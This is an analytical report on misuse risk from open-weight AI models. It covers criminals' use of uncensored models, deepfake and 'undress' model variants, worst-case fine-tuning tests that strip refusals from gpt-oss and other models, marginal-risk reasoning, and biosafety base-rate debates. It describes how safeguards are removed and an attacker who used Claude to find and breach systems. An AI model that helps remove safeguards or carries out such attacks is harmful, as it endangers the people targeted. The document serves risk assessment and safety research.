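Criminals who tried to run their own models in early 2026 were often disappointed. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found forum users of all skill levels experimenting with models whose safeguards had been removed, to avoid bans and keep their work private. These users estimated costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive" and still preferred commercial ones. This is good evidence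 that people attempted misuse and that many of their attempts achieved little.

It is also nearly a year old, and local models have improved considerably since. Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums and chat channels, reported that individual criminals were increasingly running automated open-source tools themselves in the first half of 2026. It also counted over 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for crime, but that count covers AI of every kind and doesn't measure the number of criminals or offences. Advertisements are even weaker evidence. Sophos collected several for AI-enabled criminal tools but did not validate the sellers' claims.

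Records from attackers' own computers avoid the problem of boasting. Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) analyses prompts that the security group Cisco Talos collected from such machines. The prompts came from programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which connect to hosted models, so they are evidence of real misuse of closed models but not of how often the same people used open ones. Sellers' claims can also lead people to blame the wrong kind of model. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a criminal toolkit that was advertised as custom-made AI but actually ran on public models, including Google's Gemini.

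### Image abuse

The evidence about sexual images is stronger. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a platform popular for hosting image models. Nearly all are meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. In a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers identified 2,083 deepfake variants by hand, and 96% of those depicted women.

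A small group uploaded many of these variants as well. The 34,439 variants came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts uploaded only one variant, while one account uploaded 975. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes. Uploads accelerated in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its Flux model, and by December 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai were deepfake variants.

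Hawkins and colleagues measured the availability of modified models, not how people used them. A download might lead to thousands of images or none. Some users presumably wanted non-pornographic images, such as a picture of an actor in a spacesuit. As far as the researchers could tell, the people depicted hadn't consented to those images either, but the harm is different from that of pornography.

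In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), of the non-profit AI Forensics, came closer to measuring intention. They put decoy image-editing applications on Hugging Face for a week and recorded what visitors asked for. The applications returned only error messages. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 655) sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor, and the two groups overlap.

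These figures describe attempts. Two days after publication, a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) correctly described the figure for minors as a share of requests. The number of people who made the requests is less clear, because the researchers kept no data that would identify users, and somebody who gets an error may reword the request and try again. Some of the pictures may also have shown AI-generated people.

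Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound, because they didn't advertise the applications for sexual use. But it isn't necessarily a lower bound for image editing in general. Many commercial apps will remove a background but refuse to undress a classmate, so people who want the latter look for a free tool that won't refuse. Such tools were easy to find, since only 3% of the existing applications that the researchers audited checked their output.

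The two studies also suggest that who is targeted depends on how much skill a tool demands. Hawkins and colleagues found that the variants mostly depicted famous women, since somebody has to train each one in advance. An editing model works on any photograph, so a user with no technical skill can now target a neighbour. Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of the requests to the decoys.

The best available count of actual harm comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the charity assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. This total is a minimum because the charity can count only what it finds. It also can't be broken down by model, which would be necessary to estimate the marginal risk of one release.

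### What a name reveals

Platform rules affect how uploaders label their models. Civitai bans sexual images of real people, and fewer than 0.4% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "nude" or "nsfw", while 14.5% were tagged with the milder "sexy". Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of a teenage actress that had an innocuous file name but was stored in a directory full of models clearly meant for pornography, so the directory was better evidence of its intended use than the name.

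An alarming label can also mislead. A company that tests clients' security and a gang that extorts them might both want a model described as good at hacking. Sometimes the person downloading the model is the target. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the makers of five "uncensored" models had rigged them to infect the computers of people who ran them. Users had downloaded the models 2,428 times by late November.

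A model's name is weak evidence of its modifier's intent. Suppose that 46 of 46,000 modifiers intend serious harm, and that a fifth of those 46 give their models incriminating names, as do 2% of everyone else. Then about nine malicious modifiers and 919 others use such names. A modifier who uses one has about a 1% chance of being malicious, which is ten times the average but still very low. The other 37 malicious modifiers don't use such names.

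Testing a tool avoids having to guess what it does from its name. In an August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics reports building a prototype that automatically finds Hugging Face applications able to produce non-consensual sexual images. Such testing works well when almost every use of an ability is harmful. It would be less useful for a model that writes good code, because it wouldn't show what users want the code for.

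### Do malice and skill go together?

Much of the visible evidence suggests that malicious intent and technical skill don't usually go together. The forum users in the Check Point study mostly typed in requests for malware as if using a search engine. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, still treats such an attack as a future event. An obvious explanation is that skilled people usually have better-paid and safer things to do.

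But unskilled people are also the easiest to observe. Check Point Research points out that more capable criminals leave far fewer traces in open forums. If skilled offenders stay quiet, malice and incompetence will seem to go together in any sample of forum posts, even if they are unrelated. States are the clearest counterexample, since they can hire skilled people to do harmful work.

The connection between malice and skill matters a great deal for harms that require both. Suppose again that 46 of the 46,000 modifiers intend serious harm, and that 5% of all modifiers have the skill to cause it. If malice and skill are unrelated, about two people have both. If malicious people are four times as likely as average to be skilled, about nine do, and if they are a quarter as likely, probably nobody does. The expected number varies sixteenfold across these assumptions, and none of these surveys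 measured how malice and skill are related.

More capable models could make this relationship less important. A July 2026 article in Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Anthropic's Claude vague instructions and let it find vulnerable systems, write the attack code and collect the data. The article argues that the same person could now do this with a Qwen model running locally. If that's right, the number of people able to carry out routine hacking depends more on how many malicious people there are and less on how many of them are skilled.

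## The worst actor: measuring the most that a modified model can do

Before releasing a model, its developer can test what the most capable people who modify it could make it do. This is the main attraction of the worst-actor framing, because the developer does not have to guess the intentions of thousands of strangers.

The argument for judging a release this way has four steps:

1. Anyone can obtain the weights.
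2. Someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. The strongest modified version can spread.
4. The developer should therefore judge the release by that version, not by the model as published.

Lawfare makes much the same argument, warning that as open-weight models improve, someone will remove their safeguards so that people can misuse them. All four steps of the argument can be disputed, and the last is the most doubtful.

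### How well the argument holds up

Few people own the hardware needed to run the largest open models. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the full-precision version of Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights released in July 2026, needs 2,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, or 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and even the compressed version needs eight. But people can rent this hardware, and commercial services host popular open models cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, priced a long simulated cyberattack at about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting service can watch its customers, so an attacker who wants privacy has to rent the machines and set up the model alone. Many people can't do that, but the worst-actor argument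 still holds if at least one capable attacker can.

Refusals are easy to remove, so the better objection to the second step is that the model may lack the knowledge to help. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, removing the refusals produces a model that complies but can't give the answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

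However, Casper and colleagues note that the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. They also doubt that filtering can remove knowledge of how to attack computers without removing knowledge of how to defend them, because the two overlap so much. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering worked well on models of proteins but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Filtering therefore makes a dangerous version more expensive to produce but does not rule one out, and whether the second step holds depends on how much money the imagined attacker has.

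Someone who spends a million dollars making a model more dangerous has good reason to keep it private, but can still use it. The people who publish modified models are mostly hobbyists who only remove refusals. The strongest version and the most widely shared version are therefore probably different models, though they may not differ much in what they can do. In OpenAI's study of its own model gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, not from expensive specialist training.

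The fourth step is the hardest to defend, because measuring the most that somebody could do does not predict what people will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, although it considers highly motivated attackers a concern. The model may also give the most help to someone other than the most dangerous attacker. Suppose that a release raises an expert team's chance of success from 40% to 44%, and a competent student's from 1% to 10%. The team is still more likely to succeed, but the student's chance has risen by nine percentage points, compared with four for the team. A developer who tests only how much the model helps experts would miss the larger change.

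Still, a low maximum is very informative. If the most capable attacker with the strongest version has a chance $p_{\max}$ of succeeding, nobody else should do better. When *N* people each make *a* attempts a year, the expected number of successes, *S*, has an upper limit:

$$S \le N \times a \times p_{\max}$$

Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt a year. If even the most capable has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, we should expect at most one success in 1,000 years. If the most capable has a one-in-ten chance, the limit is 100 expected successes a year, which isn't very informative because most of the 1,000 may be far less capable. So a low maximum chance can by itself provide much of the justification for a release, while a high one means that the developer needs to know more about the people involved.

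Terrorism researchers writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argue that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that the critical variable within that limit is how readily the model complies with requests. This fits closed models well. With released weights, a modifier can change how readily the model complies, so the number and skill of attackers matter more.

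### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before 2025, developers assessing the risk of an open-weight release typically reported how often the published model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it that August.

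The researchers assumed an expert attacker with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods, which were probably better than what most real attackers would have.

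The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, and the resulting version refused almost nothing while keeping its general ability. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, the two areas where they thought further training might produce severe risks. They left out a third area that OpenAI tracks, AI's ability to improve itself, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous there.

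The researchers ran four biology tests of their own and four more with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. Their own tests covered practical know-how that is hard to find in print, mistakes in laboratory procedures, experiments that had gone wrong, and written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. On the written-answer test, the published gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%, so testing only the published model can be misleading. Even the modified version did worse than experts at spotting mistakes in procedures.

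The researchers compared these results with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the in-house test of practical know-how and lower on the other three in-house tests. On SecureBio's tests, the two were about equal on average. Among open-weight models, the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but often by very little. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests and was level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

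Training for hacking achieved much less. The researchers used puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs, and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. Training raised the score on these by less than the margin of error. Removing refusals gained nothing because the original gpt-oss had never refused such puzzles. The web browser rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. The team also built five simulated computer networks, and no model, including o3, broke into any of them without hints.

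Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. Someone searching public code for flaws can make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network probably can't without being noticed.

Two results supported the release. The modified model was, on average, no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The modified model also added little to what open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision, as did threat models and available safeguards.

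### What the test could miss

The researchers did not give rival open-weight models the same further training or tools. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little danger. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the rivals could become, and an attacker can choose whichever model responds best to training.

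The true maximum may also be higher than the one the team found. A test shows only what one team managed to do, so it gives a lower bound on the maximum, although Tse and colleagues say that simulated attacks of this kind give a tighter upper bound on worst-case behaviour than ordinary testing. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they might have fallen short. Their specialist training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. Putting back material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data might also have helped.

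This last possibility is uncertain. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well in biology. The reduction seems to have made little difference, so an attacker might not gain much by reversing it.

Tests need to cover more than further training. Casper and colleagues point out that merging, compressing or removing parts of a model can also damage its safeguards, and that researchers have hardly studied these as deliberate attacks on models built to resist tampering. Trying every combination would take too much computing power. The Singapore Consensus says that worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, but that it is unclear how to do this rigorously.

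A model may also become more capable after release without any change to its weights. Wallace and colleagues cite experiments in which software that helped a model keep track of its progress and pass tasks to other copies of itself made it better at hacking. Anyone can later combine such software with an old model, so a worst-case test gradually goes out of date.

Test scores also don't directly measure harm. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon, and finding an error in a written procedure doesn't test the physical work of growing or releasing a biological agent. Nobody knows whether five more points on such a test would double an attacker's chance of success or leave it unchanged. We can use the results to rank models, but not to set a value for $p_{\max}$.

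### The gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference safeguards make in models of different sizes. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate these capabilities by multiplying two figures:

$$\text{effective capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

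Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on harmless multiple-choice questions about related knowledge. Multiplying them reflects the idea that a model is dangerous only if it both answers dangerous requests and is able to help.

The researchers tested Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy in biology rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while modified ones complied with up to 95%. If every modified model had complied with 95%, effective capability would have risen from about 0.52 for the smallest model to 0.81 for the largest. Most of the originals stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. The gap between original and modified models also widened with size in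 Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models.

These figures probably understate how much size matters. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get 25% right by guessing. The smallest Llama model scored 30 points above that, and the largest scored 60 points above it. Some ways of removing safeguards also made a model's ordinary answers worse, but less so for larger models.

Tests with the safeguards in place become more misleading as models grow. A large model and a small one may both score close to zero, even though the large one would give far more help once somebody removed its refusals.

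The measure is rough. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. They measured compliance and accuracy on different questions, so multiplying the two overstates the danger if a model knows less about dangerous subjects than about related harmless ones. A small gap also doesn't always mean that a model is safe. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Its gap on those tasks would be close to zero because it had no working safeguards to remove.

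### Worst-case tests of 2026 releases

When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Inkling is a later example, for which Thinking Machines describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities and tests by four outside organisations. One of these, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

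Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient", and also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. This is sensible, because a model can make an attack easier for beginners without doing anything new to an expert. The model card gives no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals, so readers can't tell how narrow the margin was.

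Two government institutes, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), have tested another model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The institutes describe no further training of the model, so this was not a full worst-case test. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so the results may be close to what a version without refusals would achieve.

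Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The gpt-oss study used different networks, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, in August 2025 gpt-oss could not break into any simulated network without hints, and less than a year later an open-weight model occasionally finished a long attack by itself. The simulated network Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks once somebody had given it a way in.

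### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by marginal risk. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers had recommended comparing open models with closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then developed the idea into a method for assessing the misuse of open models, the first full statement of it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

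1. Specify the threat model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that exist already.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps about defences are easy to neglect. A model that writes more convincing phishing emails might add little harm if banks already stop most of the resulting fraud. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. They also found that some researchers disagreed because they had looked at different steps and made different assumptions.

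How much a release adds to the risk depends on the baseline. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, while the best American closed models reached step 28.5, so its release added nothing new compared with them. But GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, had reached only step 11. Compared with that model, Kimi K3 greatly advanced what people could run without supervision. The open-weight baseline is the relevant one for attackers whom a closed model's developer would have banned.

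OpenAI's biology comparison raises a similar problem. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. Real attackers probably got less, since OpenAI could detect and ban them. If so, the comparison understated what gpt-oss added.

A baseline also rises with every release. AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If each developer compares a new model only with the latest one available, a series of acceptable steps can end in an unacceptable place. Suppose that each release multiplies the risk by $1 + g$. After *n* releases, an initial risk $R_0$ has become

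$$R_n = R_0 (1+g)^n$$

If each release adds 5% to the existing risk, the risk doubles after about 15 releases and quadruples after about 29, even though no developer in the series would have added more than 5%.

Measurement error makes gradual improvement harder to notice. Some of the tests in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several points wide. If each of ten successive models scored three points higher than the last, every developer might truthfully report no improvement beyond the margin of error, even though scores had risen by 30 points in all.

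Marginal risk also depends on the order of release. Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week. The first to publish adds all the risk and the second adds almost none, so each has a reason to wait for the other. But if each expects the other to publish soon, both may decide that their own release makes no difference, and publish. Marginal risk is therefore useful for comparing a release with not releasing, but it is a poor way to limit total risk.

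Wallace and colleagues recognised the danger and recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated growth in capability should change the point at which they stop releasing models. With little extra effort, developers could also compare each later release with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of January 2026.

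### Deciding how strong the attacker should be

Worst-actor tests need a limit on the attacker's skill and resources. Otherwise, the worst actor is a government that could build a better model itself, and testing what it could do with the weights would not help much in estimating the effect of releasing them. OpenAI set the limit at an expert with a seven-figure budget. An expert with ten times that budget might have produced a more dangerous model, while one with much less might have done little more than remove refusals.

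Nuclear security has an established policy for this problem, called the design basis threat. It is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear site's operators must plan for, including their numbers, skills, equipment and possible help from insiders. Operators choose fences, guards and procedures to defeat those attackers, and regulators check whether these defenses would work. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to prepare for a well-trained, armed group that may have explosives and an accomplice on the staff. It keeps the details secret and stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. American plant operators don't have to be able to defeat an attack by an enemy state, since defending against one is the government's job.

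The policy makes the worst-actor framing workable by stating where an operator's responsibility ends, but the framing still depends on judgements about probability. Officials include a truck bomb but not an invading army partly because they think a truck bomb is the more plausible threat to a power plant. Similarly, someone who tests a model against an attacker with $5 million but not one with $500 million is judging which attackers are likely and who else will deal with the rest.

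A regulator sets the design basis threat for every nuclear plant in its country, whereas OpenAI chose the imagined attacker for a test of its own product. If other developers pick weaker attackers, their results will look better without their models being safer. A shared description of the attacker, specifying its budget, skills and permitted tools, would make the results comparable.

Regulators can also revise the threat that nuclear operators must defend against. The American commission did so after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and plants had to strengthen their defences. A developer can retest a released model against a stronger attacker and warn people about the result, but it can't strengthen the copies that people have already downloaded. The attacker in a pre-release test should therefore be at least as capable as any the developer expects over the model's useful life, including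 people with better tools and cheaper computing than anyone has at release.

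## Base rates: what dual-use biology teaches about rare events

A worst-case test measures what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone will try or succeed. Analysts can estimate the rate of common crimes from last year's figures, but mass-casualty attacks are so rare that there is little to count. Biologists faced the same problem a decade ago, when they argued about whether experiments on flu viruses might start a pandemic. Their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million, even though they used the same accident records.

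Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that scientists' long experience with dual-use research (work that can do both good and harm) should guide the testing of AI models. Much of that experience is about how estimates go wrong.

### Counting events and opportunities

A base rate is the number of past events divided by the exposure, the amount of opportunity for them to happen. Analysts measure exposure in units such as laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year) or person-years. The reference class is the set of past cases they consider similar enough to include.

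The choice of reference class can greatly change the base rate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. But such lists include hoaxes and threats, and only one of the 42 incidents, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anybody. The base rate is therefore about one a year if all incidents are counted, but one in 43 years if only deadly attacks are.

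Sometimes the analyst has to adjust the rate by judgement. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 known or possible uses of biological weapons by states in 85 years, which is about 20% a year. They halved this to 10% because many cases happened during wars between great powers, which are rare. Halving the rate is reasonable, but dividing it by five would be too.

Exposure can be just as uncertain. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have four biosafety levels, and much of the flu research took place at level 3 or enhanced versions of it. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), nobody knows how many level-3 laboratories there are worldwide. The United States alone had 1,362 in 2008.

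### A pandemic every few thousand years, or every 33 billion

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. The disputed experiments enabled bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a sample calculation. US laboratories working with the most tightly regulated microbes and toxins had reported four infections at level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global spread. Multiplying the two gives the risk of a pandemic:

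$$\frac{4}{2{,}044} \times (5\% \text{ to } 60\%) \approx 0.01\% \text{ to } 0.1\% \text{ per laboratory-year}$$

A different set of records, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is an infection risk of about 1% per full-time worker per year, which gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

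To estimate deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They reported a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a later ethical analysis, quotes the original totals without correcting them. With the inputs as stated, one laboratory-year would cause between 1,700 and 1.6 million expected deaths.

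Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied that these figures did not reflect the precautions in his laboratory. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he started from the same US reports. None of the infections in them involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infection at less than one in 70,000 person-years. He then reduced this rate in several steps and concluded that an infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

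*Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, by Lipsitch and Inglesby, objects to every step. The table shows how much each step lowers the estimate for Fouchier's laboratory.

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections on record, and only ten people with access | 14-fold | Zero cases do not prove a rate that low |
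| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10-fold | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3-fold | Many workers in the original records were vaccinated too |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5-fold | The records already reflect prompt treatment |
| Treated, vaccinated staff shed less virus | 100-fold | Five- to eightfold is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100-fold | Somebody has to notice the exposure first |
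| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2-fold | The experiments were meant to show what could spread in humans |

The reductions multiply to a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier had data for some of them, such as the effectiveness of vaccines and antiviral drugs, but had to assume a number for others, including the tenfold reduction for cabinets and training.

Fouchier was right that the original reference class was a poor match. It consisted of ordinary laboratories and bacterial infections, whereas his staff handled viruses in airtight cabinets. But the absence of viral infections is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year, hardly lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. The upper limit should be higher still, because many of those laboratory-years involved no viruses.

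A more serious problem is that several of the reductions, including those from antiviral drugs and quarantine, depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Suppose that these two measures together cut the risk 500-fold when somebody does, but that one exposure in ten goes unnoticed. The overall reduction is then only about tenfold, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the unnoticed cases. This worry is realistic, given that Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which dangerous material left a secure laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated.

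### Adding up the laboratories

Fouchier's estimate covered one laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, estimated the risk from everyone doing this research. If each of *n* laboratories has a probability $P_1$ of an escaped infection each year, the chance of at least one escape in *y* years is

$$E = 1 - (1 - P_1)^{yn}$$

Klotz assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years. At the 0.2% rate from the US records, the chance of an escape is 45%. At Fouchier's rate of one in a million, it is 0.03%. Klotz also assumed that one escape in ten would cause a pandemic that killed 140 million people. Even at Fouchier's rate, the expected toll is still 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year.

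Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, answered that just over a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous precautions. A later paper, *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, put the number at 14 as of 2017. Using 14 instead of 30 roughly halves Klotz's result. The chance of spread matters far more. Replacing Klotz's 10% with Fouchier's figure of about one in 100,000 would reduce the 4,200 expected deaths to less than one. Fouchier conceded that his tenfold reduction for precautions was an assumption that needed more analysis, and that biosafety measures can't stop somebody from deliberately taking a virus out of the building.

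The National Institutes of Health paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for a full assessment of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study mostly avoided estimating absolute risks. The lead investigator's summary, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), instead compares modified viruses with natural ones. This is easier because workers presumably spill both equally often, so the unknown accident rate cancels out. Estimates of marginal risk for AI models have the same advantage, but they also leave the total risk unknown.

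Gryphon had very little data for estimating absolute risk. According to passages quoted in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015), the team knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years. It then supposed that three had gone unreported, and calculated that a pandemic would occur once every 750 to 5,000 years. Three is also the 95% upper bound on the expected number of infections when none are recorded, so the result is better read as a cautious limit than as a best guess.

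More than ten years later, outsiders still find official judgements about this research hard to check. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), says the health department should publish more about how it assesses the risks.

### Attackers choose, accidents don't

Laboratory accidents, such as a slip with a pair of scissors, aren't timed to do the most damage, so the accident rate at one laboratory is a fairly good guide to the rate at another. Someone who steals a virus, however, chooses the time, target and method, and can avoid the precautions that would contain an accident.

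Laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate anyone who falls ill, so few accidental infections start an outbreak. Someone who steals a pathogen and secretly infects a member of the public bypasses these safeguards. According to Casagrande's summary, Gryphon calculated that one such attack every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as all the laboratory accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore doubled Gryphon's accident estimate to allow for deliberate misuse, which is right only if attacks happen about that often.

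In 2006 the US government tried to estimate the risk of bioterrorism by breaking an attack into a long series of steps and asking experts for the probability of each, as engineers do for nuclear reactor accidents. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended against relying on the assessment in that form. One of its main objections was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, when terrorists are intelligent and respond to defences.

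A hypothetical example shows the error of assuming that attackers won't respond to defenses. Analysts believe that terrorists have an 80% chance of attacking a stadium, where they would succeed half the time, and a 20% chance of attacking a station, where they would succeed 40% of the time. The overall chance of success is 48%. Guards at the stadium would cut the success rate there to 5%. If the terrorists are still 80% likely to choose the stadium, the overall chance falls to 12%. If they notice the guards and all switch to the station, it falls only to 40%.

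In a different criticism, Brown and Cox argued in 2011 that even unbiased, well-trained experts can mislead a defender, because attackers may know things the experts don't. Suppose one plan in ten would work, and attackers can find out in advance which. A defender may correctly estimate that the average plan has a 10% chance of success, but attackers will launch only the plans that work, so every actual attack will succeed. This is a particular concern for released weights, because an attacker can test a model privately as often as necessary and act only when the results look good.

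Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in 2010, after the committee's report. They accepted that attackers adapt, but thought probabilities could still usefully express a defender's uncertainty about attackers' choices. They recommended combining these methods with others, such as game theory, since no single method was likely to be enough. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, draws on the wider debate to recommend keeping models simple, discussing the threat in words as well as numbers, and including a representative range of expert opinion.

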